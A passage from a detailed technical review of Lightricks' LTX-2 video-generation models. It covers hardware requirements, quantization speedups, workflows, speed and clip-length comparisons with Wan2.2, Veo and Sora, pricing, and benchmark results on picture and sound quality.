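| 32 GB | RTX 5090 | 4 seconds at 720p in 25 seconds (NVIDIA); 5 seconds at 1080p in about a minute with LTX-2.3 in FP8 (Hippotes) |

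The 16 GB row has two resolutions because NVIDIA recommends 540p in one part of its guide and 720p in another. NVIDIA also suggests reducing the frame rate to 15 per second for scenes with little movement, such as a close-up of someone sitting still. A clip at that rate has about 40 percent fewer frames than one of the same length at 24 per second.

NVIDIA's recommendations are for reasonable waiting times, and patient users can go beyond them. For example, Codeshrew's RTX 3090 lacks FP8 arithmetic, and the FP8 file is larger than its 24 GB of VRAM. In February 2026 it still generated five-second clips with sound in about 96 seconds at 1280 × 720 and about 198 seconds at 1920 × 1088. These times are for the distilled model with its upscaling stage and exclude loading the model.

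The format made the biggest difference to loading on that computer. The first clip at 720p took about three and a half minutes with FP8 and 13 minutes with BF16. Loading the BF16 version filled the computer's 64 GB of RAM and pushed another 33 GB onto the disk, compared with about 10 GB for FP8. For someone who makes one clip at a time, a RAM upgrade may therefore save more time than a faster card. People who make many clips can queue them together so the model loads only once.

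### How much faster the small formats are

NVIDIA announced its support for LTX-2 at the CES consumer electronics show in January 2026. It reported that video and image generation was three times faster and used 60 percent less VRAM with NVFP4, and was twice as fast and used 40 percent less VRAM with FP8.

These speeds reflect both the formats and several months of work by NVIDIA that made ComfyUI 40 percent faster on its cards; the announcement gives the results with "all combined". A chart in NVIDIA's *Open Source AI Tool Upgrades Speed Up LLM and Diffusion Models* compares software from September 2025 with software from January 2026. The figures are also averages over several models. For LTX-2, the same post puts the memory saving from FP8 at 30 percent, which fits the sizes of Lightricks' files.

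In March, at the Game Developers Conference (GDC) in San Francisco, NVIDIA lowered its speed figures to 2.5 times for NVFP4 and 1.7 times for FP8, again including the 40 percent. Its tests that month included LTX-2 on an RTX 5090, generating 100 frames at 512 × 768 pixels in 20 steps.

Hippotes provides a comparison without the ComfyUI improvements, because every run used the same software. On an RTX 5090, the distilled LTX-2.3 took 87 seconds in BF16, 61 in FP8 and 54 in NVFP4. Each run generated 121 frames at 960 × 544 pixels in eight steps, doubled the width and height, and refined the result in four more steps. The times leave out loading the model and encoding the prompt. Dividing NVIDIA's figures by 1.4 makes them roughly comparable:

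| Speed compared with BF16 | NVFP4 | FP8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA, January 2026, divided by 1.4 | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| NVIDIA, March 2026, divided by 1.4 | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Hippotes, LTX-2.3 | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |

The three rows agree fairly well, so NVIDIA's figures are believable once you exclude the software improvements. NVFP4 alone won't triple the speed. Most of the gain in Hippotes' test came from the move to FP8, and NVFP4 saved only another seven seconds.

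Some of the FP8 gain may come from using less memory rather than from faster arithmetic. In BF16, the LTX-2.3 transformer is too large for a 32 GB card and has to stream some of its weights, while in FP8 it can fit. If FP8 already removes the streaming, NVFP4 has less left to improve. NVIDIA says NVFP4 runs the matrix multiplications three to four times as fast as BF16, but attention, decoding and the other work take as long as before. If those multiplications made up 60 percent of the time (an invented figure) and became 3.5 times as fast, generating the whole clip would be only 1.75 times as fast.

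### From a Blender scene to a 4K clip

A written prompt gives little control over where things are in the frame. The workflow in NVIDIA's CES announcement started from a 3D scene instead, and LTX-2 filled in the movement between two finished pictures. The detailed guide followed in March, by which time the workflow used LTX-2.3. Generative AI Newsroom's *NVIDIA Video Generation Guide* (2026) lists a discussion of the guide under 26 March.

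To make the cellar clip this way, a user would go through five steps:

1. **Make the objects.** A set of AI models turns descriptions such as "heavy oak door" into 3D objects. Users can also model their own or download them.
2. **Build the scene.** The user arranges the objects in Blender, a free 3D program, and places the camera.
3. **Make the first and last pictures.** Blender produces a depth map, a grey picture that records how far everything is from the camera. The image model FLUX.1 combines it with a prompt to make a realistic picture with the same layout. The user does this once with the door open and once with it shut.
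4. **Generate the video.** LTX-2.3 receives both pictures and a description of what happens between them.
5. **Enlarge it.** NVIDIA's upscaler, RTX Video, raises the finished frames to 4K.

The 3D objects can be rough because FLUX.1 takes only their shapes and distances from the depth map and adds the wood grain itself. The version of FLUX.1 in this workflow is for non-commercial use, so a studio would need to get permission from Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX.1, or use a different image model.

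A clip may not end on the final picture the user supplied, which NVIDIA lists as a known problem. It advises increasing the strength of that picture or pinning it 12 frames before the end to give the model some leeway in reaching it. The problem gets worse in longer clips, where people's appearance can also change, so NVIDIA recommends keeping such clips to five seconds. For general use, it suggests staying under 257 frames, or about 11 seconds.

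#### RTX Video

RTX Video is a small model that sharpens edges and removes compression artifacts in finished frames. Unlike LTX-2's own upscaler, it works on pixels, and the main model does not refine the result. RTX Video is therefore fast and uses little memory, but it cannot add convincing detail that the original lacks, such as wood grain on a door that was a smooth brown surface. For this reason, NVIDIA advises users who like a 1280 × 704 clip to generate it again at 1920 × 1088 before doubling it to 4K.

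TweakTown's *Upscale AI-generated videos to 4K from 720p with NVIDIA's RTX Video* reported from CES that NVIDIA's upscaling tool cuts the time for a 10-second 4K clip from 10 minutes to 3. The upscaling takes seconds, so nearly all of the three minutes must go into generating the smaller clip. The time saved is therefore relative to slower ways of reaching 4K, and LTX-2 itself runs no faster. NVIDIA had planned to release the tool for ComfyUI in February, and announced at GDC in March that it was available.

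### LTX Desktop

ComfyUI requires users to connect processing blocks on a screen, which can intimidate beginners. At GDC, NVIDIA promoted a simpler view with a prompt box, a few settings and a button. Lightricks had gone further that month with LTX Desktop, a free video editor with the model built in. GamesBeat reported in *LTX launches AI model capable of generating 4K-quality creative videos* that the editor came out together with LTX-2.3.

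In the editor, users can generate clips from text, images or recordings and edit them on a timeline. "Retake" replaces part of a clip, and "Extend" makes a clip longer. If only the slam in the cellar clip looks wrong, users can redo it without generating the spoken line again. Version 1.3.0, current in November 2026, also lets users operate the editor from a browser on another device on the same network, so a laptop can use the graphics card in a desktop computer.

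LTX required 16 GB of VRAM in its LTX-2.3 version. The current version uses LTX-2.5 by default and requires 24 GB of VRAM (32 GB is recommended), along with 32 GB of RAM and at least 100 GB of disk space. On computers below the minimum, the editing tools still work but local generation does not. Retake and Extend still use LTX-2.3 when run locally.

The same update lets Macs with Apple's own chips and at least 32 GB of memory generate clips locally. The earlier version sent Mac users' requests to Lightricks' servers. Macs with 32 GB are limited to five-second clips at 540p, and full use requires 48 GB.

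Local generation has no fee per clip, and footage can stay on the computer. Prompts can too, if the user chooses the local text encoder. LTX also offers to encode prompts on its servers, which frees a lot of VRAM but sends the text to the company.

### LTX-2.5 at home

LTX's *System Requirements* repeats the 32 GB minimum for LTX-2.5 and recommends an A100 or H100, both data-centre processors. Lightricks published the model's transformer, text encoder and decoders as separate files, which makes it easier to combine formats. The transformer is available in BF16, NVFP4 and INT8, an eight-bit format that works only in ComfyUI.

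*LTX-2.5 render subset* collects the INT8 files needed to make a clip. They total 39.7 GB, of which the transformer takes 21.5 GB, the text encoder 15.4 GB and the other three files together less than 3 GB. *LTX-2.5 FP8 + NVFP4 Quantized Weights*, by the Hugging Face user vonkaiser, reduces the total to about 32.5 GB by storing the text encoder in NVFP4 and the transformer in FP8. That is still slightly more than an RTX 5090 can hold at once, even without activations. DDB's smallest set has a 13.6 GB transformer and an 11.2 GB text encoder, so either fits on a 16 GB card by itself, though the transformer leaves little room for the clip.

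Lightricks' NVFP4 file had a problem at the August launch. In *LTX-2.5 distilled NVFP4 fails in ComfyUI*, a Hugging Face discussion, an RTX 5090 owner reported that the file stopped with an error as soon as denoising began. The INT8 file worked on the same computer. Others had the same problem with the NVFP4 file, and Lightricks fixed it.

The company's instructions also conflict on software. The system requirements list CUDA 12.7 or newer, but LTX's *How to Run a Video Generation Model Locally* specifies 13.2, so 13.2 is the safer choice. LTX's quantization guide says the company's Python code supports only the FP8 format for LTX-2.5, but the model card gives a setting for loading the NVFP4 file with that code.

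As with LTX-2, people are running the model on much smaller cards than the official minimum. Guillaume127 generated the 99-second clips on a 24 GB card. In August 2026, LabMike3D's *LTX 2.5 on RTX 3060* reported good speed and quality on a 12 GB card with ComfyUI's default workflow. Nobody seems to have tested systematically which lengths and resolutions work at each memory size. DDB notes that complete measurements do not yet exist even for the 16 and 24 GB cards these smaller files are meant for.

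## Speed and clip length compared with Wan2.2, Veo 3 and Sora 2

Lightricks' main speed claim is that LTX-2 runs about 18 times faster than Wan2.2-14B, Alibaba's open model for video without sound, on the same processor. The figure is believable and comes largely from LTX-2's stronger compression. But it measures a single denoising step, and the gap for a finished clip depends heavily on how people run each model. Sora 2 and Veo 3 are harder to compare because outsiders cannot run them on their own hardware.

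### Why one step is 18 times faster

HaCohen and colleagues found that one step of the Euler solver took 22.30 seconds with Wan2.2-14B and 1.22 seconds with LTX-2, making LTX-2 18.3 times as fast per step. They ran both models on one H100 with 121 frames at 720p. They set CFG=1, so each step needed only one run of the transformer.

Wan2.2-14B has two networks of 14 billion parameters each, one for the noisy early steps and one for the later steps. Only one runs at a time, so a step takes about as long as it would with a single 14-billion-parameter model. The *Difflet Engineering Report* (2026) from Yotta Labs, which builds software for running such models, treats Wan 2.1 and Wan2.2 as the same architecture for this purpose. The compression figures in *Wan* (2025), Alibaba's paper on Wan 2.1, should therefore also apply to Wan2.2-14B.

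In that design, each latent covers 8 × 8 pixels over four frames, and the transformer joins four neighbouring latents into one token. For the test clip, this gives:

- **Wan2.2-14B at 1280 × 720:** 31 × 45 × 80 = 111,600 tokens
- **LTX-2 at 1280 × 704:** 16 × 22 × 40 = 14,080 tokens

Wan2.2 has about 8 times as many tokens as LTX-2 and 63 times as many pairs of tokens to compare. The measured speed ratio of 18 falls between the two because only attention works on pairs. The transformer's other layers process each token separately, so their compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

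*Wan* makes it possible to estimate how the two costs combine. It reports that attention can take up to 95 percent of training time at a million tokens. If the same balance holds during generation, the time for a step with s tokens is proportional to

s + s² / 52,600

The first term represents the ordinary layers and the second represents attention. They are equal at 52,600 tokens. At a million tokens, the second is 19 times the first, so attention makes up 95 percent of the total. The formula gives about 348,000 units for Wan2.2 and about 17,800 for LTX-2, a ratio of 19.5. That is close to the measured 18.3, given that the formula ignores the differences between the two networks.

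Compression therefore speeds up generation by reducing both the number of tokens and the number of comparisons for each one. By this estimate, attention takes about two-thirds of Wan2.2's time but a fifth of LTX-2's. HaCohen and colleagues say the speed gap widens for larger and longer clips. This is consistent with the formula, in which the ratio approaches 63 as clips grow.

### From one step to a whole clip

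A real clip takes many steps, and most of them need guidance. *Wan* gives about 50 as the typical number of steps, and ordinary guidance runs the transformer twice per step. Multiplying Lightricks' times by the number of runs gives these estimates for 121 frames at 720p on one H100:

| Version | Transformer runs | Estimated time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wan2.2-14B, 50 steps with guidance | 100 | 37 minutes |
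| LTX-2, 40 steps with three runs each | 120 | 146 seconds |
| Wan2.2-14B, distilled to 4 steps (hypothetical) | 4 | 89 seconds |
| LTX-2, distilled, 8 steps | 8 | 10 seconds |

LTX-2 is about 15 times faster than Wan2.2 when both models run in full and about 9 times faster when both are distilled. The distilled LTX-2 is 228 times faster than the full Wan2.2, but most of that difference comes from distillation. Neurohive's *LongLive-2.0* describes a distilled version of the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2 that needs four steps, or two with an added LoRA.

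Other shortcuts speed up Wan. Its developers found that the transformer's results change little between some steps, and reusing those results made the 14-billion-parameter model 1.62 times faster. Spreading the work over several processors increases its speed almost in proportion to their number. LTX's comparison page lists one to two minutes for Wan2.2 through a cloud service, far less than 37 minutes. It also lists a price of about $0.08 per second of video, or 40 cents for a five-second clip. At the $5.19 an hour that Yotta Labs lists for an H100, 40 cents pays for less than five minutes of processor time, so the service almost certainly uses such shortcuts.

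The frame count in the test also favours LTX-2. According to LTX, Wan2.2 usually makes 81 frames at 16 frames per second, which is about five seconds of video. LTX-2 needs 121 frames for that length at 24 frames per second. An 81-frame Wan2.2 clip has 75,600 tokens, so by the formula above a step would take about 12 seconds instead of 22. For five seconds of video in each model's usual format, LTX-2's lead per step drops to about 10 times, although Wan2.2's motion would be less smooth.

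Lightricks could also have compared LTX-2 with the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2, a harder test because that model compresses video more strongly than the 14-billion-parameter version. If it joins latents into tokens in the same way as the larger model, the test clip has 27,280 tokens, only about twice as many as in LTX-2. HaCohen and colleagues give no timing for the smaller model.

In two other ways, the test puts LTX-2 at a disadvantage. First, it skips LTX-2's usual procedure of drafting the clip at half the width and height. By the same formula, a draft step would take about 0.26 seconds, so 40 guided steps and three refinement steps would take about 35 seconds instead of 146. Wan2.2 users can also generate a smaller clip and enlarge it, but they need a separate upscaler. Second, LTX-2's time includes generating the soundtrack, while Wan2.2 users who want sound must run a second model.

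Decoding would add less than one percent to the full LTX-2's 146 seconds but almost nine percent to the distilled version's 10 seconds, based on ComfyUI Wiki's figure of 0.84 seconds for LTX-2.3's decoder. In the fastest systems, decoding can take longer than denoising. *FastFrames* (2026), a paper on near-instant video generation, measured 101 milliseconds on an H100 for one run of a small transformer at 720p and 408 milliseconds for a standard VAE.

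### Timings from outside Lightricks

Yotta Labs timed both models on an H100. A step took 0.31 seconds for LTX-2 with 49 frames at 704 × 480, and 0.55 seconds for Wan2.2 with 9 frames at 832 × 480. LTX-2's clip had 4.6 times as many pixels, so the model was about 8 times faster per pixel. That is roughly the speedup expected from the token counts alone, since attention takes little compute in such small clips. But a normal Wan clip is far longer than nine frames, so this is weak evidence about everyday use.

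The full runs took 25 seconds for LTX-2 and 49 for Wan2.2. Both times include loading the model, and the 20 denoising steps took only about a quarter of each. Someone who restarts the program for every clip would therefore notice much less than an 18-fold difference.

HaCohen and colleagues call LTX-2 faster than Ovi, the open model that also generates sound, but give no figures. In another independent test, *Efficient Audio-Visual Generation via Synchrony-Aware Cross-Modal Sparse Attention* (2026) timed complete runs of Ovi and LTX-2.3 on A800s, which are older NVIDIA data-centre processors. Ovi took 449 seconds to make five seconds of video at 960 × 960, while LTX-2.3 took 255 seconds to make ten seconds at 1280 × 704. The frames have nearly the same number of pixels, so LTX-2.3 was about 3.5 times faster per second of video. Part of that lead comes from the settings, because Ovi ran 50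 steps at full size, while LTX-2.3 ran 30 at half size and 3 at full size.

A test in the same paper supports the explanation for LTX-2's speed. A method that skips many of the comparisons in attention cut Ovi's time by 23 percent but LTX-2.3's by only 4 percent. Attention evidently takes a small share of LTX-2.3's time, as the token counts suggest, although the test left the model's final refinement steps unchanged.

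Nobody seems to have published complete runs of LTX-2 and Wan2.2-14B at the same size, with and without distillation. Until someone does, "roughly 10 to 15 times faster" is a safer summary than "18 times faster" when comparing versions that run in a similar way.

### Clip length, then and now

In January 2026 HaCohen and colleagues wrote that LTX-2's 20 seconds exceeded the limits of its rivals. The figures on LTX's later comparison page differ from those in the paper:

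| Model | LTX-2 paper | LTX's comparison page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sora 2 | 16 seconds | 15 seconds, or 25 with the Pro subscription |
| Veo | 12 seconds (Veo 3) | 4 to 8 seconds (Veo 3.1) |
| Wan | 10 seconds (Wan 2.5) | About 5 seconds (Wan2.2) |
| FLUX 3 | Not listed | 20 seconds |
| Seedance 2.5 | Not listed | 30 seconds |

The figures in both columns come from Lightricks, not from the rival companies. The 12 seconds for Veo 3 looks like a mistake, since a newer version is unlikely to have a shorter limit. If it is, correcting it would increase LTX-2's lead over Veo. Sora 2 Pro, however, has a limit of 25 seconds, which is longer than LTX-2's.

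LTX-2 no longer holds the record for clip length. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 can make a continuous 30-second shot, and FLUX 3, from Black Forest Labs, matches LTX-2's 20 seconds. Neither had open weights when LTX compiled the page.

These limits apply to a single generation. Veo 3.1 can extend a finished clip repeatedly, to about 148 seconds in total. Lightricks sells a similar service that can continue a long video. LTX's *Pricing* limits each extension to 505 billed frames, about 21 seconds at 24 frames per second, including both the new footage and the old frames used as context.

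#### What goes wrong after 20 seconds

HaCohen and colleagues report that in clips longer than roughly 20 seconds, content drifts over time, synchronization worsens and scenes become less varied. In the cellar clip, for example, the actor's face might slowly change, or the sound of the slam might come slightly before the door shuts.

The cause is probably training rather than the amount of computation. A 40-second clip at 1280 × 704 has 106,480 video tokens, slightly fewer than Wan2.2-14B processed in Lightricks' speed test. But LTX-2's settings limit positions in time to 20 seconds, so a longer clip uses positions that were presumably absent from the model's training.

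One solution is to generate shorter pieces within that range and join them. *FlowLong* (2026) does this with LTX-2 in windows of 121 frames. Each window overlaps the previous one by about 2.7 seconds and adds about 2.4 seconds of new video, and the method blends the overlapping parts during generation. The audio windows match the video windows to within 40 milliseconds. A one-minute video takes 25 windows, so the model processes about two seconds of video for every second it delivers. The first and last windows are not directly connected, so small changes can still add up.

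Live video requires a bigger change. In LTX-2, tokens from the start of a clip take information from tokens at the end, so no part of the clip is ready until all of it is. *Vorch-Streamer* (2026) argues that using fewer steps cannot solve this, and that the model must learn to generate each moment using only earlier ones. The paper describes a joint video and audio model that was retrained this way on 80,000 artificial clips of talking avatars and reached 27 frames per second. Neurohive reports that LongLive-2.0, built on the silent 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2, also makes long videos in real time at 720p.

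#### Several shots in one clip

With LTX-2.5, a user could ask for a single clip that shows the outside of the cellar, then the actor slamming the door, then a close-up of his face. According to Runpod, a company that rents out graphics processors, users of earlier open models had to make each shot separately and hope that the character still looked the same. Runpod names one exception, MiniMax H3, which came out shortly before LTX-2.5.

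When LTX-2 generates the shots in a single pass, tokens in the close-up can use information from tokens in the earlier shots, which helps keep the face, lighting and voice consistent. But the shots have to share one clip, and ComfyUI lists a range of 2 to 20 seconds for the hosted fast version, so three equal shots could each last up to about 6.7 seconds.

Automatic duration does not raise the limit either. SGLang, a program for running AI models on servers, keeps the estimated length between 1 and 20 seconds by default. LTX's comparison page lists "Auto Duration" in place of a maximum length for LTX-2.5 clips. The feature is useful when a prompt calls for a shot with a natural length, such as a quick glance or a slow pan, but ComfyUI describes it as experimental.

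### How fast LTX-2.5 is

Lightricks compares its models' speed with the waiting times of closed services. In October 2025, SiliconANGLE reported the company's claim that LTX-2 could make a six-second clip in five seconds, while Sora 2 typically took one to two minutes. LTX's comparison page now lists 6.8 seconds for LTX-2.5, about one minute for Veo 3.1 Fast, about three minutes for standard Veo 3.1, and 180 seconds for MiniMax H3.

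These times are listed under the heading "8 sec FHD", meaning eight seconds at 1080p, but some are for 720p clips. The page marks the times for FLUX 3 and Seedance 2.5 as 720p. According to *LTX releases LTX-2.5* (van Weelie, 2026), LTX's own time of 6.8 seconds is for a ten-second 720p clip, made from an image on two GB200s, which are among NVIDIA's fastest processors. An eight-second 1080p clip has 1.8 times as many pixels, so it would probably take longer.

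The comparison also sets a model on dedicated hardware against public services, where a customer's waiting time can include a queue and the number of processors is unknown. The way a model is run can change its speed greatly, as MiniMax H3 shows. vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for running models on servers, tested a distilled version of H3 that needs 4 transformer runs instead of 49. On eight B300s, it made a ten-second clip in 8.7 seconds, about a twentieth of the 180 seconds in LTX's table. LTX-2.5 is still faster, at 6.8 seconds on two processors, but its lead is far smaller than the 26 to 1 implied by the 180-second figure, and the clips may differ in resolution.

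Higher-quality settings take much longer. Hugging Face's *Sol-LTX-Infer demo videos (B300 / sm_103, CUDA 13)* lists 99 seconds for LTX-2.3 to generate a ten-second 1080p clip on one B300 GPU, using a high-quality two-stage pipeline. Optimized software and four-bit arithmetic reduced this to 41 seconds.

LTX models also run on Amazon's Trainium processors. Yotta Labs measured 0.35 seconds per LTX-2 step on a Trainium3, compared with 0.31 on NVIDIA's H100 and 0.16 on its B300. In November 2026, Hugging Face reported a run on Trainium3 that produced 10 seconds of video in 22 to 23 seconds.

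### Prices per second

Lightricks publishes its own prices, and its comparison page lists those of its rivals. All the prices here are in dollars per second of video, with sound except for Wan2.2:

| Model | 720p | 1080p | 4K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LTX-2 Fast / Pro (withdrawn) | Not offered | 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.16 / 0.24 |
| LTX-2.3 Fast / Pro | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.24 / 0.32 |
| LTX-2.5 Fast / Pro | 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.30 / 0.39 |
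| Veo 3.1 Lite / Fast / Standard | 0.05 / 0.10 / 0.40 | 0.05 / 0.10 / 0.40 | Up to 0.60 |
| Sora 2 / Sora 2 Pro | 0.10 / 0.30 | Pro only, 0.50 | Not offered |
| Wan2.2 (through fal.ai) | About 0.08 | Not offered | Not offered |

At 1080p, LTX-2 Fast cost less than half as much as Veo 3.1 Fast does in this table. LTX-2.5 Fast costs more than three times as much as LTX-2 Fast did, and more than Veo 3.1 Fast. Lightricks has also raised the 1080p price of LTX-2.3 Fast, which was $0.04 in an older copy of LTX's *Pricing*. With automatic duration, customers pay for the length the model chooses, though prepaid accounts need enough credit for the longest possible clip.

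Because the weights are public, customers can also buy from other companies. DeepInfra's *LTX2-Distilled-Diffusers* offers the distilled LTX-2 for $0.036 per second. Renting a processor can be cheaper for anyone who keeps it busy. The full model takes an estimated 35 seconds to generate a five-second clip, excluding loading and decoding. At $5.19 an hour, that would cost about five cents, or one cent per second of video.

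## Picture and sound quality compared with Sora 2, Veo 3 and open models

In outside tests, LTX-2 beat Ovi overall and came close to Sora 2 on speech, sound quality and timing. It falls well behind the closed models on on-screen text, physical events and long prompts. Lightricks' claim that viewers rate it about as highly as Veo 3 and Sora 2 is therefore plausible for simple scenes such as the cellar clip, but doubtful for complicated ones. By November 2026, its successors scored just below Veo 3.1 on single shots, and another open model, MiniMax H3, scored above them all.

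### Lightricks' own evidence

HaCohen and colleagues asked people to compare LTX-2's clips with those of open and closed models on how real the picture looked, how good the sound was and how well the two were synchronized. They report that LTX-2 "significantly outperforms" Ovi and that its scores are "comparable" to those of Veo 3 and Sora 2. They don't give the scores or say how many people took part, how many clips they saw or who chose the prompts. Without the scores, "comparable" could mean that viewers chose LTX-2 half the time or 40 percent of the time.

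The other evidence is a public ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 6 November 2025, LTX-2 ranked third for video made from an image and fourth for video made from text, ahead of Sora 2 Pro and Wan2.2-14B. This ranking is stronger evidence than the preference study because Artificial Analysis is independent of Lightricks, but it covers only the picture. It also predates the release of the weights by two months, so it must be based on the version on Lightricks' servers, which may have run with different settings from those people use at home.

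### LTX-2 against MOVA, Ovi and a cascade

*MOVA*, a paper by the team behind the rival open model of the same name, contains a much more detailed comparison. The team used Verse-Bench, a set of 600 starting images with text prompts, and added 132 harder scenes of its own. It ran the rival models at 720p with their recommended settings. One rival was a cascade, in which Wan2.1 made a silent video and MMAudio added the sound.

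The comparison uses seven automatic measures:

- Timing error estimates, in seconds, how far the sound is shifted from the picture. If the cellar door shuts at 2.0 seconds and the bang comes at 2.3, the error is 0.3. A network called Synchformer makes the estimate.
- Content match compares the sound and the picture as wholes. A clip of a dog scores well if its soundtrack contains barking, even if the barks come at the wrong moments. This measure uses a network called ImageBind.
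- Lip distance and lip confidence both come from SyncNet. The distance measures how badly mouth and speech fit at their best alignment, and the confidence measures how clearly that alignment beats the others.
- Sound clarity (the Inception Score) rises when a sound classifier can easily tell what each clip contains and the clips together cover many kinds of sound.
- Speech quality (DNSMOS) predicts the rating from 1 to 5 that listeners would give.
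- Speaker errors, familiar from MOVA's guidance test, are the share of the transcribed dialogue that has the wrong words or the wrong voice.

| Measure | LTX-2 | Ovi | Wan2.1 + MMAudio | MOVA 720p | MOVA 720p, stronger guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing error (lower is better) | 0.451 | 0.515 | 0.260 | 0.485 | 0.370 |
| Content match | 0.213 | 0.190 | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.297 |
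| Lip distance (lower is better) | 7.261 | 7.468 | – | 8.048 | 7.094 |
| Lip confidence | 6.109 | 6.378 | – | 6.593 | 7.452 |
| Sound clarity | 3.066 | 3.680 | 4.036 | 3.936 | 3.814 |
| Speech quality | 3.635 | 3.516 | – | 3.671 | 3.751 |
| Speaker errors (lower is better) | 0.220 | 0.436 | – | 0.149 | 0.218 |

LTX-2 beat Ovi on five of the seven measures. The largest gap was in speaker errors, where Ovi had twice as many. This supports the less ambitious half of Lightricks' claim, and the team that made the comparison had no reason to favor LTX-2.

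With ordinary guidance settings, MOVA was better than LTX-2 at assigning dialogue to the right speaker but had a slightly larger timing error. With stronger guidance between sound and picture, MOVA beat LTX-2 on all seven measures, but it made barely fewer speaker errors than LTX-2 made.

People also compared the models' clips in pairs, casting more than 5,000 votes on how well each clip followed the prompt and on its timing, lip movements, picture and speech. MOVA was rated 1113.8 on a scale where every model starts at 1000, which means it would beat a model rated 1000 about two times in three. It won more than half of its comparisons with every rival, including LTX-2, and more than 70 percent of those with Ovi and the cascade, so LTX-2 was evidently its closest competitor.

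The prompts used in the vote favoured MOVA. Its developers translated half of the English speech prompts, presumably into Chinese, the other language they built MOVA to speak. It is unclear how well LTX-2 supports Chinese, so some of the votes it lost may reflect its pronunciation rather than its general quality.

### AVGen-Bench: strong speech, weak lettering

The most useful comparison with the closed models is *AVGen-Bench* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at two Chinese universities and Microsoft Research Asia. They tested 12 systems on 235 prompts, including film trailers, cooking lessons, music lessons and chemistry experiments. GPT-5.2 drafted the prompts and people selected them. Most clips were 10 seconds long at 720p, but Veo 3.1's were 8 seconds and Sora 2's were 12. For the open models, the researchers used the published weights with default settings, so the LTX-2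 scores are for a model that a home user can run.

Software measured the picture, sound and timing. For harder judgements, the researchers combined specialist programs with Google's Gemini. To score lettering, for example, one program reads the text in every frame, and Gemini checks it against the prompt and the scene. To score musical pitch, a program transcribes the notes it detects, and Gemini checks whether they match the prompt, such as one specifying a C major scale.

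| Measure | LTX-2 | LTX-2.3 | Sora 2 | Veo 3.1 Fast | Wan 2.6 | Ovi | Wan2.2 cascade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture quality (out of 1) | 0.828 | 0.858 | 0.848 | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.839 | 0.936 |
| Sound quality (out of 10) | 6.84 | 7.11 | 5.91 | 6.64 | 7.15 | 6.31 | 6.60 |
| Timing error, seconds | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Lip error, frames | 4.76 | 2.00 | 4.50 | 2.39 | 4.32 | 5.40 | 5.38 |
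| Lettering | 24.76 | 54.17 | 74.84 | 75.10 | 76.95 | 41.36 | 48.46 |
| Consistent faces | 48.53 | 45.06 | 51.17 | 52.77 | 49.27 | 49.05 | 36.23 |
| Musical pitch | 5.75 | 1.38 | 7.81 | 3.13 | 1.75 | 11.25 | 3.44 |
| Speech | 87.07 | 86.66 | 88.63 | 94.53 | 89.33 | 76.49 | 53.40 |
| Natural motion (out of 5) | 4.05 | 3.99 | 4.05 | 3.68 | 3.69 | 3.93 | 3.90 |
| Physical outcomes | 60.20 | 64.31 | 78.95 | 67.43 | 66.92 | 52.92 | 54.11 |
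| Following the whole prompt | 66.59 | 65.22 | 88.89 | 86.27 | 80.98 | 57.45 | 60.63 |
| Total | 56.62 | 59.97 | 64.16 | 67.87 | 62.97 | 52.02 | 53.29 |

Scores run from 0 to 100 unless the row states another scale, and lower is better in the two error rows. LTX-2 ranked ninth of the 12 systems. LTX-2.3 ranked seventh, behind every closed model and ahead of every other system built on open weights.

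The total hides how close LTX-2 is to Sora 2 in some respects. The two tie on natural motion and are within two points on speech, while LTX-2 has the better sound quality. The formula for the total explains the gap of 7.5 points:

total = 0.2 × picture and sound quality + 0.2 × synchronization + 0.6 × average of the other seven scores

Each of those seven scores therefore counts for 0.6/7, or about 8.6 percent, of the total. LTX-2 is 50 points behind Sora 2 on lettering, which accounts for 4.3 points of the gap in their total scores. Most of the remaining gap comes from following the whole prompt and from physical outcomes. A user who wants a short scene with dialogue and no signs would notice a much smaller difference than the gap in total scores.

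People who need lettering could start from a picture instead of a text prompt. When Zhou and colleagues gave MOVA starting images from two image models, the combinations scored 65 and 68 for lettering. LTX-2 also accepts a starting image, so the same approach should help, at least while the lettering stays in view.

The physics prompts often leave out the result, so the model has to supply it. One describes sodium dropped into water. The metal should float and react, but almost every model got this wrong, usually by making it sink. Another sets up a Newton's cradle without stating how many balls should swing out. Lightricks warns that LTX-2 has no explicit reasoning or model of the world, and suggests using a language model to write more detailed prompts. That should help here, because the prompt could then state that the sodium floats.

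The most surprising row in the table is picture quality, where LTX-2 scored lowest of all 12 systems only months after ranking near the top at Artificial Analysis. The scores come from Q-Align, a program that rates visual and technical quality. The soft hair and edges that Farbman later admitted to could explain part of the low score. The hosted version may also have looked better than the downloadable one at its default settings. Still, LTX-2 and Sora 2 are fairly close on picture alone in both sources.

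#### How far to trust these scores

Ten experts also judged 85 of the tasks. The correlation between their ratings and the automatic ones was 0.97 for lettering (1 is perfect), 0.83 for speech and only 0.55 for musical pitch, where the experts also disagreed with one another. Every model scored below 12 out of 100 for pitch, so LTX-2's 5.75 mainly reflects an inability to play requested notes that all the models share.

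The researchers scored LTX-2's clips three more times. Lettering scores ranged from 26.3 to 27.7, compared with 24.8 in the main results, and pitch scores ranged from 5.9 to 8.8. Gaps of two or three points on these measures therefore mean little, but the 50-point gap in lettering is far too large to be explained by variation in scoring.

### What the cascade's timing means for joint generation

In MOVA's test, the cascade had the smallest timing error, 0.260 seconds against 0.451 for LTX-2, and the best content match. These results count against one of Lightricks's arguments for joint generation, that each medium can adjust to the other.

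The result makes sense for impact sounds. Once the video exists, the second model can find the exact frame in which the door shuts and place the bang there. LTX-2 has to work out the timing of the shut and the bang together, starting from random noise. Joint generation is evidently not necessary for good timing when the picture determines the sound.

The advantage does not appear in every test. Zhou and colleagues paired Wan2.2 with a different sound model, HunyuanVideo-Foley, and this cascade had the same timing error as LTX-2, 0.23 seconds. They measured the error with the same network as MOVA's developers but used different prompts.

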